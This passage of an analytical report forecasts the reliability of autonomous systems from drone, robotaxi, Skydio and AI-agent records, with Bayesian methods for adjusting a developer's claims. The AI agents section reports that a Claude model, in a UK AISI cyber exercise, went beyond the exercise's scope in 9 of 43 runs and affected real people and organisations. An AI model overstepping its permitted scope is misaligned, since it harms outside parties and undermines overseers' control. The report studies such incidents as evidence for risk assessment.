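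The institute examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes. They judged that a person would have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate from the same study.

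Tesla's figures come from Fortune (2026), which counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, Texas.

| Operator and events counted | Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Waymo, any reported injury, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
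| Waymo, serious enough to report to police, 2021 to 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Tesla, all reported crashes, to January 2026 | 17.5 | 2.0 or 4.4 |

Waymo's advantage is too large to be due to chance. Its serious-injury rate is based on only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on the human benchmark.

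Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56. Its San Francisco rate is 90 percent lower than the human rate there, but only 66 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix.

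Waymo also assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56 and Waymo's overall advantage falls from 82 to 74 percent. The benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

Tesla's record is much more ambiguous. Fortune compared it with two human rates. The taxis crashed about four times as often as people by Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, and about eight times as often by an estimate based on federal guidelines. Neither comparison adjusts for the trivial contacts that operators report. If only 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, its rate of such crashes would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the institute's human rate of 4.06. That adjustment is probably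 too generous to Tesla, because the reporting threshold rose in 2025 and the data should now include fewer trivial events.

Later reports don't settle the matter. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, says that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles and that remote operators intervened five times. If so, part of the record describes software with human help. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes in two months for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, but without the mileage they can't be turned into a rate. Four happened at walking or jogging pace during driverless service. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver, so the developer's own testing was the rougher use, as it was with the V-BAT.

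Insurers have doubts even about Waymo. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants claims data on how often losses occur, what causes them and what repairs cost before its members charge different rates for automated miles. Repair costs matter because a car covered in sensors could crash less often and still cost more to insure.

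Waymo's record also gives some idea of how fast a driverless system improves. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell. Relative to human drivers, the overall injury rate has barely changed. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles and the same reduction after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). At 271 million miles, the figure is still 82 percent. If crashes had followed the growth curve fitted to the Reaper, with an exponent of 0.55, the reduction would have reached about 85 percent. Expansion into new areas may have hidden some improvement, since the March figures included Atlanta for the first time. Even so, a forecaster has no reason to assume that a driverless system will keep improving at the Reaper's pace.

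Crash rates in testing and in service are harder to compare in this record. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the institute's study, 25 happened with a human supervising. The number of supervised miles would show whether the cars crashed more often once the supervisor left, but operators don't have to report it.

### Small drones with onboard autonomy

Skydio's dashboard shows one incident per 2,633 flights for April to June 2026. Technical malfunctions account for about half of the incidents, human factors for two-fifths and the environment for the rest, including ten bird strikes. If flights average 20 minutes, the rate is about 114 incidents per 100,000 hours. That is 50 times the Reaper's lifetime mishap rate, but the comparison means little because a Skydio incident may be far less serious than the loss of a Reaper.

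Skydio decides what counts as an incident, and its choice affects the published rate. About half the flights used a dock, a box the drone takes off from and returns to. The drone landed in the dock 99.91 percent of the time, which implies roughly 180 landings elsewhere in the quarter. Skydio says most of these were not crashes, because the drone came down beside the dock or at a safe alternative site. There were only about 150 incidents in total, so counting every missed dock as a failure could more than double the published rate. Customers might want to count some of these landings, such as one on the wrong roof.

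The dashboard also leaves out two models, the X10D and X2D, because they don't transmit flight logs.

Skydio reports that flights per incident rose by more than 50 percent in a single quarter. Part of that increase comes from a change in the mix of flights, as when the Air Force's combined drone rate looked better because Reapers replaced Predators. Flights from docks are three times as reliable as flights with a handheld controller, and their number doubled. If total flights stayed level, docks went from a quarter of flights to half. That shift would raise flights per incident by 25 percent even if neither kind of flight became safer. The rest may come from the new software, but the two changes happened at the same time.

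These figures are useful to someone buying an X10 for similar work, but they are of little use for judging other autonomous drones. They can't be used to measure the gap between test and service because the dashboard has no test results to compare with the customers' flights.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many steps on a computer, such as writing files and running programs. Its results can vary from run to run, and an average score doesn't show how much they vary on each task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of test runs. It might always succeed at nine tasks out of ten and always fail at the tenth, or it might have a 90 percent chance of success on every run of every task. If a buyer picks one task at random and repeats it ten times, the chance of ten successes is 90 percent in the first case and 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, in the second. The buyer needs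 results from repeated runs of each task to know which case applies.

Repeated runs also reveal rare misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise in which the model had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 36 percent. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

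It would be a mistake to treat 21 percent as the failure rate of AI agents. Anthropic's own searches give entirely different numbers, depending on the exposure:

| Runs counted | Serious incidents found | One incident per |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's security exercise | 9 in 43 | 5 runs |
| Anthropic's first search of security tests | 3 in 141,000 | 47,000 transcripts |
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 in 481 million | 120 million transcripts |

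The models and the definitions of an incident differ between these rows, but most of the spread probably comes from how much opportunity the models had to cause one. The widest search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts in which the model had little chance to reach an outside system. An hour of flight exposes every Reaper to roughly similar hazards, whereas a "run" can be anything from a harmless question to an attack exercise on the open internet. An agent's failure rate is therefore worth applying only to work with similar tasks and permissions.

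The incidents are also hard to class as either testing or service, because all of them harmed or reached real systems during evaluations. To measure how failure rates differ between testing and service, a developer would have to publish both rates for the same version of an agent, one from a benchmark and one from the same kind of work for customers. Developers that keep full logs could calculate both, but few such pairs are public.

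### Which class to use for which number

| Reference class | Level of failure | Rate of improvement | Gap between test and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military drones | Useful for engines, airframes and weather, poor for software decisions | Useful for slow hardware fixes | Best public evidence, though from few systems |
| Driverless taxis | Good for driving in similar cities | Fair, and slower than the Reaper's recently | Poor, since supervised mileage is missing |
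| Small autonomous drones | Fair for the same model and work | Weak, since the software and the mix of flights changed together | None |
| AI agents | Good only for matching tasks and permissions | Weak, since models and tests keep changing | Would be the best match, but data are scarce |

No class is best in every column, and a forecaster can take different numbers from different classes. For example, none of the failure rates in the first three rows is relevant to an AI agent that schedules hospital staff. The gap between performance in tests and in service might still be relevant, because it reflects how developers test and how customers use what they buy.

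### The case for discarding the aircraft record

A sceptic could accept all of this and still reject the aircraft record as evidence about AI. Frayed wires, ice and worn propeller parts destroyed many of the drones, and these causes don't apply to a language model. The AI failures that worry people most, such as every copy failing at once or a model behaving differently under test, have no close equivalent in the mishap tables. A number from a bad reference class may also be worse than no number, because it looks precise and people anchor on it.

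Even a well-chosen comparison class can mislead about an individual member. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, gives the example of airliners. Most large types have had low accident rates, but at certification the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be as safe as the others or one of the rare ones that kill many passengers, and the class average does not answer that. Waymo seems to agree, since it decides whether to release new software through a separate safety assessment and uses its crash record as a check afterwards.

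These objections are good reasons not to apply the Reaper's mishap rate to an AI agent. They are weaker reasons not to expect a similar gap between reliability in tests and in service, since that doesn't require the two systems to fail in the same way. The turret in the Army's vehicle test failed far more often once soldiers drove the vehicle under its own power. An AI agent could likewise do worse in service because customers give it tasks and permissions its developer never tried. Nobody has shown that the gap is the same size for AI, and the differences described above mostly suggest that it could be larger.

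Discarding the record also leaves the forecaster with only the developer's tests or expert opinion. Tests are rarely long enough to assess the risk of severe failures. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the 3/T rule requires 300 million miles without one to show that a driverless car is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Waymo's entire driverless record is slightly shorter than 300 million miles and spans many versions of the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also argue that the required mileages are infeasible, and they criticise earlier analyses for ignoring what was known before road testing began. Such prior knowledge can include experience with older systems or a proof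 that part of the software is correct.

The assumed rate of one catastrophic accident per 100,000 hours for small drones shows how wrong expert opinion can be when nobody checks it against an accident record.

The aircraft gap is therefore worth keeping as a rough starting point, with a wide margin, until closer evidence is available. The drone evidence on required and demonstrated reliability comes from only three systems, so a buyer who can get matching test and service results for three or four AI agents doing similar work should use those instead.

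## Adjusting a test-stage claim for deployment

Suppose a developer says that its AI agent, which processes invoices, fails once in 500 hours. The buyer has no test and service results for similar agents, so the aircraft gap has to serve as a starting point. A forecast then takes eight steps:

1. Fix the definition of failure and the unit of exposure.
2. Find out which stage of testing the claim comes from.
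3. Work out how much of the result could be chance.
4. Reweight the test conditions to match the expected use.
5. Apply a discount factor, with a range.
6. Correct the field reports for failures that nobody reported.
7. Update the forecast with the field results.
8. Choose the results that would stop the deployment or widen it.

The buyer has to finish the last step before deployment begins, because it is tempting to relax a limit once the results are in.

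### What the 500 hours mean

This buyer counts a failure whenever somebody has to undo or redo the agent's work, and measures exposure in hours the agent spends working. A developer might count only crashes, or include hours the agent spends waiting for a reply. If an agent is idle half the time, one failure per 500 total hours is one failure per 250 working hours.

The log should also record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and fails twice in each way. A log that lists only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously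 can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the invoice agent, the log should count fraudulent invoices paid separately from genuine ones held up.

The developer explains that the figure comes from tests by its own staff, where the agent failed four times in 2,000 hours. The 95 percent Poisson interval for four failures is 1.1 to 10.2, so the underlying failure rate in those tests could be between one in 195 hours and one in about 1,800. The buyer should also ask which failures the developer left out. The National Research Council's *Operational Test and Evaluation* (2015) recommends that testers report every failure and document why they discount any. If the developer had blamed two more failures on a faulty test and dropped them, the raw result would be six failures in 2,000 hours, or one in 333.

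Suppose the agent failed twice in 1,600 hours on routine invoices and twice in 400 hours on disputed ones. The buyer expects the same mix of work, so the expected rate stays at one failure in 500 hours. A different buyer, who will split the agent's hours equally between the two kinds, should expect 0.5 × 1/800 + 0.5 × 1/200 failures per hour, which is one failure in 320 hours.

### Choosing a discount factor

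In the drone tests, the six ratios of required to demonstrated hours have a geometric mean of 3.3. Dividing 500 by 3.3 gives a forecast of one failure about every 150 hours.

The forecast also needs a range. A simple way to get one is to treat the discount factor as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits ratios, because being too high by a factor of two then counts the same as being too low by a factor of two. The natural logarithms of the six ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.92, and 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The range is therefore

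3.3 ÷ e^(1.645 × 0.92) to 3.3 × e^(1.645 × 0.92), or about 0.7 to 15

The estimated failure rate is between one every 33 hours and one every 690 hours. By this calculation, there is about a 10 percent chance that the system is at least as reliable as the developer claims.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because four of the six ratios describe parts of one system. Including the chance variation in the developer's four failures would widen it to about 0.6 to 18. The example omits this variation because the drone ratios, some of which are based on only a few failures, already contain similar variation.

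A more serious weakness of the ratios is that they compare test results with requirements. The Reaper's 500 hours was a target, whereas the developer observed the agent's 500 hours in testing. A shortfall from a requirement depends on how ambitious the requirement was, so it can be much larger than the drop from one test to the next. The drone ratios would be the right kind of evidence if the agent's 500 hours were a design target, but for a test result they are a substitute.

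The closest direct evidence is from the Army vehicle with the turret, whose failure rate rose by an estimated factor of 2.3 between developmental and operational testing. With that factor, the agent would fail about once in 220 hours. But this evidence is from a single vehicle and doesn't cover the further step from operational testing to service, so the example keeps the factor of 3.3 and its wide range.

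Analysts can also easily discount twice for the same gap. Reweighting the vehicle's first test to match its expected use raised the whole vehicle's predicted failure rate by a factor of about 1.2, judging by the turret's share of failures before and after. That left a factor of only 1.9 between the reweighted prediction and the operational test. Someone who reweighted the results and then applied the full factor of 2.3 would have predicted an increase by a factor of 2.8.

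The buyer with many disputed invoices faces the same problem. Part of the usual gap between tests and service arises because the work differs, and the figure of one in 320 hours already allows for that. Dividing 320 by the full 3.3 counts that difference twice and gives one in 97 hours, which is probably too pessimistic.

### Updating on field data

The range for the discount factor is a prior, meaning what the buyer believes before seeing field data. Bayes' theorem combines it with the data. The arithmetic is easy if the prior for the failure rate is a gamma distribution with a shape a and a number of hours b, which has mean a/b.

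The lognormal prior can be converted into a gamma with the same mean and spread. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so the mean discount factor here is about 5.0 and the mean failure rate is one in 99 hours. The gamma's shape is 1 ÷ (e^(σ²) − 1), or 0.76, and b is the shape divided by the mean rate, or 75 hours. The mean rate is higher than the median of one in 150 hours because a small chance of a very unreliable agent pulls it up. The mean is the appropriate figure for a buyer budgeting for repairs.

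The gamma's convenience comes from its formula. If λ is the true failure rate per hour, the prior is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The Poisson probability of x failures in t hours is proportional to

λ^x × e^(−tλ)

Bayes' theorem says to multiply them, which gives

λ^(a+x−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with x added to the shape and t added to the hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the same rule for software. The buyer's prior counts as an imaginary earlier record of 0.76 failures in 75 hours, and the real record is added to it.

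Suppose the agent now works 400 hours for the buyer and fails twice:

(0.76 + 2) ÷ (75 + 400) = 2.76 ÷ 475, or one failure in 172 hours

The field data alone give one in 200 hours, so the prior has moved the estimate only a little. The 90 percent range is one in 80 to one in 680 hours, and the developer's claim still has about a 10 percent chance of being right. The field record doesn't need to be discounted, because it already comes from deployment, but it has to come from one version of the agent.

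### How much the prior matters

The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015) advises analysts to document where a prior came from and to test how much the answer depends on it. In the next table, the median discount factor stays at 3.3 while the width of the prior varies. The last column shows the results if users reported only half of the failures.

| 90% range of the discount factor | Gamma shape and hours | Mean rate before field data | After 2 failures in 400 hours | If half went unreported |
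|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 to 6.6 | 5.1 and 710 | 1 in 139 hours | 1 in 156 | 1 in 128 |
| 0.7 to 15 | 0.76 and 75 | 1 in 99 hours | 1 in 172 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.33 to 33 | 0.16 and 9.3 | 1 in 58 hours | 1 in 189 | 1 in 97 |

After 400 hours, the three estimates differ by about a fifth. Using the vehicle's 2.3 as the median, with the middle row's spread, would give one in 184 hours. Underreporting affects the estimate more than any of these choices, so the buyer would do better to check a sample of the agent's work than to refine the prior.

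Multiplying the hours of use by the fraction of failures that users report corrects for underreporting. If users report half of all failures, 400 hours of use produce, on average, as many reported failures as 200 fully monitored hours would. The middle row then becomes 2.76 ÷ 275. Doubling the count to four failures instead gives nearly the same mean, but it makes the range too narrow because it treats two guessed failures as observed.

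The gamma approximation works well in this example, giving one failure in 172 hours where numerical integration with the lognormal prior gives one in 173. The approximation works badly when the record has no failures. After 400 hours without a failure, the gamma in the middle row gives one failure in 625 hours, while the lognormal gives one in about 340. The widest gamma gives one in about 2,600, which is five times better than the developer claimed. A gamma with a small shape parameter puts much of its weight on rates near zero, so a wide gamma prior is not cautious, and the lognormal is safer to use after a record with no failures.

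### When to stop and when to widen

Suppose the buyer can tolerate one failure per 100 hours and plans a first stage of 400 hours, with full reporting. The middle prior gives these results:

| Failures in 400 hours | Updated mean rate | Chance that the true rate is within the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 270 hours | 96% | Widen |
| 2 | 1 in 172 hours | 88% | Widen |
| 3 | 1 in 126 hours | 74% | Repeat the stage |
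| 4 | 1 in 100 hours | 56% | Repeat the stage |
| 5 | 1 in 82 hours | 38% | Stop |

A stage without failures would also lead to wider use, and more than five failures would stop the deployment.

The buyer can calculate how often this rule would go wrong. An agent that fails once in 50 hours, twice the tolerable rate, would average eight failures and has a 1.4 percent chance of having two or fewer. An agent that exactly meets the developer's claim has a 95 percent chance of moving straight to wider use. The rule is less reliable for agents near the tolerable rate. An agent that fails once in 100 hours has a 24 percent chance of moving straight to wider use and a 37 percent chance of being stopped.

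These thresholds apply to failures that somebody can correct. For more serious failures, such as a leak of customers' bank details, a sensible rule is to stop after the first one and find the cause.

### Why this fails for rare catastrophes

Suppose the agent could also wipe out the company's payment records, and the buyer will accept that at most once in 10 million hours. Even if the true rate were 100 times higher, the agent would have a 99.6 percent chance of getting through 400 hours without doing it. The first stage therefore provides almost no evidence about this risk. By the 3/T rule, the buyer would need 30 million hours without such a loss. A thousand copies running continuously would take more than three years to reach that total, and the developer would probably replace the software several times before then.

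A discount factor can't make up for missing test evidence. The drone ratios describe failures frequent enough to count in a test, and no such test supports a claim of one catastrophe in 10 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how general this problem is. They took an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

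t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion, or about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not absurd.

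Prior knowledge of a system's reliability helps only if that knowledge is very strong. For example, someone who needs the median time to the next failure to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000 hours, has to believe before the test starts that the median is a million hours.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

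They also asked whether reliability growth curves could avoid this problem. For one program from an earlier experiment, the fitted trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

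Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system makes one decision a month and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the required test shrinks to 16 days. An AI agent that rarely takes an irreversible step might qualify. But the test must also check whether each simulated decision was correct, which can take much longer than making the decision. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks the decisions can be trusted.

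### The argument over driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar reasoning to cars. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than American drivers. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour.

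In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that this answers a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could justify letting large numbers of the cars onto the roads, but Jones's calculation assumes they are already there.

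A popular AI agent could accumulate 30 million hours quickly, so the evidence may eventually exist, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Philip Koopman added in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that changes in the surroundings can invalidate evidence from earlier miles, just as software updates can.

### Staged release

A developer can limit this risk by deploying the system on a small scale first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding deployment in stages, keeping the risk of a mishap acceptable at each one and using safe operation so far as evidence for the next expansion. The developer then has to be confident only that the next stage will be acceptably safe, which is a much weaker claim than safety over the system's whole life.

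Under the 1993 formula, expansion is slow for someone with no prior knowledge. Setting t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) to 90 percent gives t = t₀ ÷ 9, so 400 clean hours justify only 44 more at that confidence. Doubling the total at each stage means accepting a 50 percent chance of a failure every time. Faster expansion requires either evidence from outside the field record or being willing to accept a failure.

Staged release works best when an early failure does limited harm. If one copy of the agent could do as much damage as a thousand, starting with one copy makes catastrophes less frequent but no less severe.

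### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Salako and Muhammad describe two frameworks for safety cases for autonomous systems. The standard UL 4600 sets out how to scrutinise the evidence, and under Assurance 2.0, the developer explicitly addresses "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong.

A safety case has an advantage over a discount factor because it can use facts about the design. Suppose the agent can delete payment records only through a separate program that checks each request. If the agent makes a harmful request once in 10,000 hours and the checker wrongly approves one in 1,000 of these requests, the records are lost once in 10 million hours. Under the 3/T rule, supporting the agent's rate takes 30,000 hours without a harmful request, and supporting the checker's rate takes 3,000 correct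 refusals. Both are feasible. British nuclear regulators took a similar approach when they refused to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed better protection had to add separate safeguards.

The multiplication is valid only if the two programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. An agent and a checker built on the same AI model could easily fail on the same inputs.

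Safety cases also depend on judgement about how much each piece of evidence is worth. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A safety argument can satisfy everyone and still be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

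### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect of such doubts with a new type of airliner. Suppose 90 percent of certified types have an accident rate of at most one in 10 million flights, but 10 percent turn out to have a rate of one in 100. The risk on a new type's first flight is then up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The claim of one in 10 million hardly affects the answer, which comes almost entirely from the chance that the claim is wrong.

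Safe operation soon rules out the worst possibilities. A type that crashes once in 100 flights would almost never survive 1,000, so after 1,000 safe flights the risk in this example falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. But that result depends on how often the bad types crash. If they crash once in 1,000 flights, about a third of them complete 1,000 flights safely, and the risk after 1,000 safe flights is still about 4 in 100,000.

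Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by using the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. The assessor states only beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90 percent confidence that the design meets its goal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the RAND question. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. One who starts only 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

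These numbers are easier to follow as odds. Confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent means 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. Starting from 10 percent, or 1 to 9, it has to multiply them by 171. For the invoice agent, 90 percent confidence that it destroys records no more than once in a billion hours would cut the required 30 million hours to about 7.5 million. Good evidence from before deployment therefore reduces the hours needed afterward, but the conclusion then depends mostly on whether the 90 percent was justified.

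Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the most cautious confidence level may give an optimistic average failure rate, so the worst case should be calculated separately for each measure.

They also calculated how many miles a new version of the software would need. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99 percent confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80 percent about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. A developer that updates its agent every few weeks would therefore need to be almost certain that each update is no worse, or it would never accumulate enough miles before the next one.
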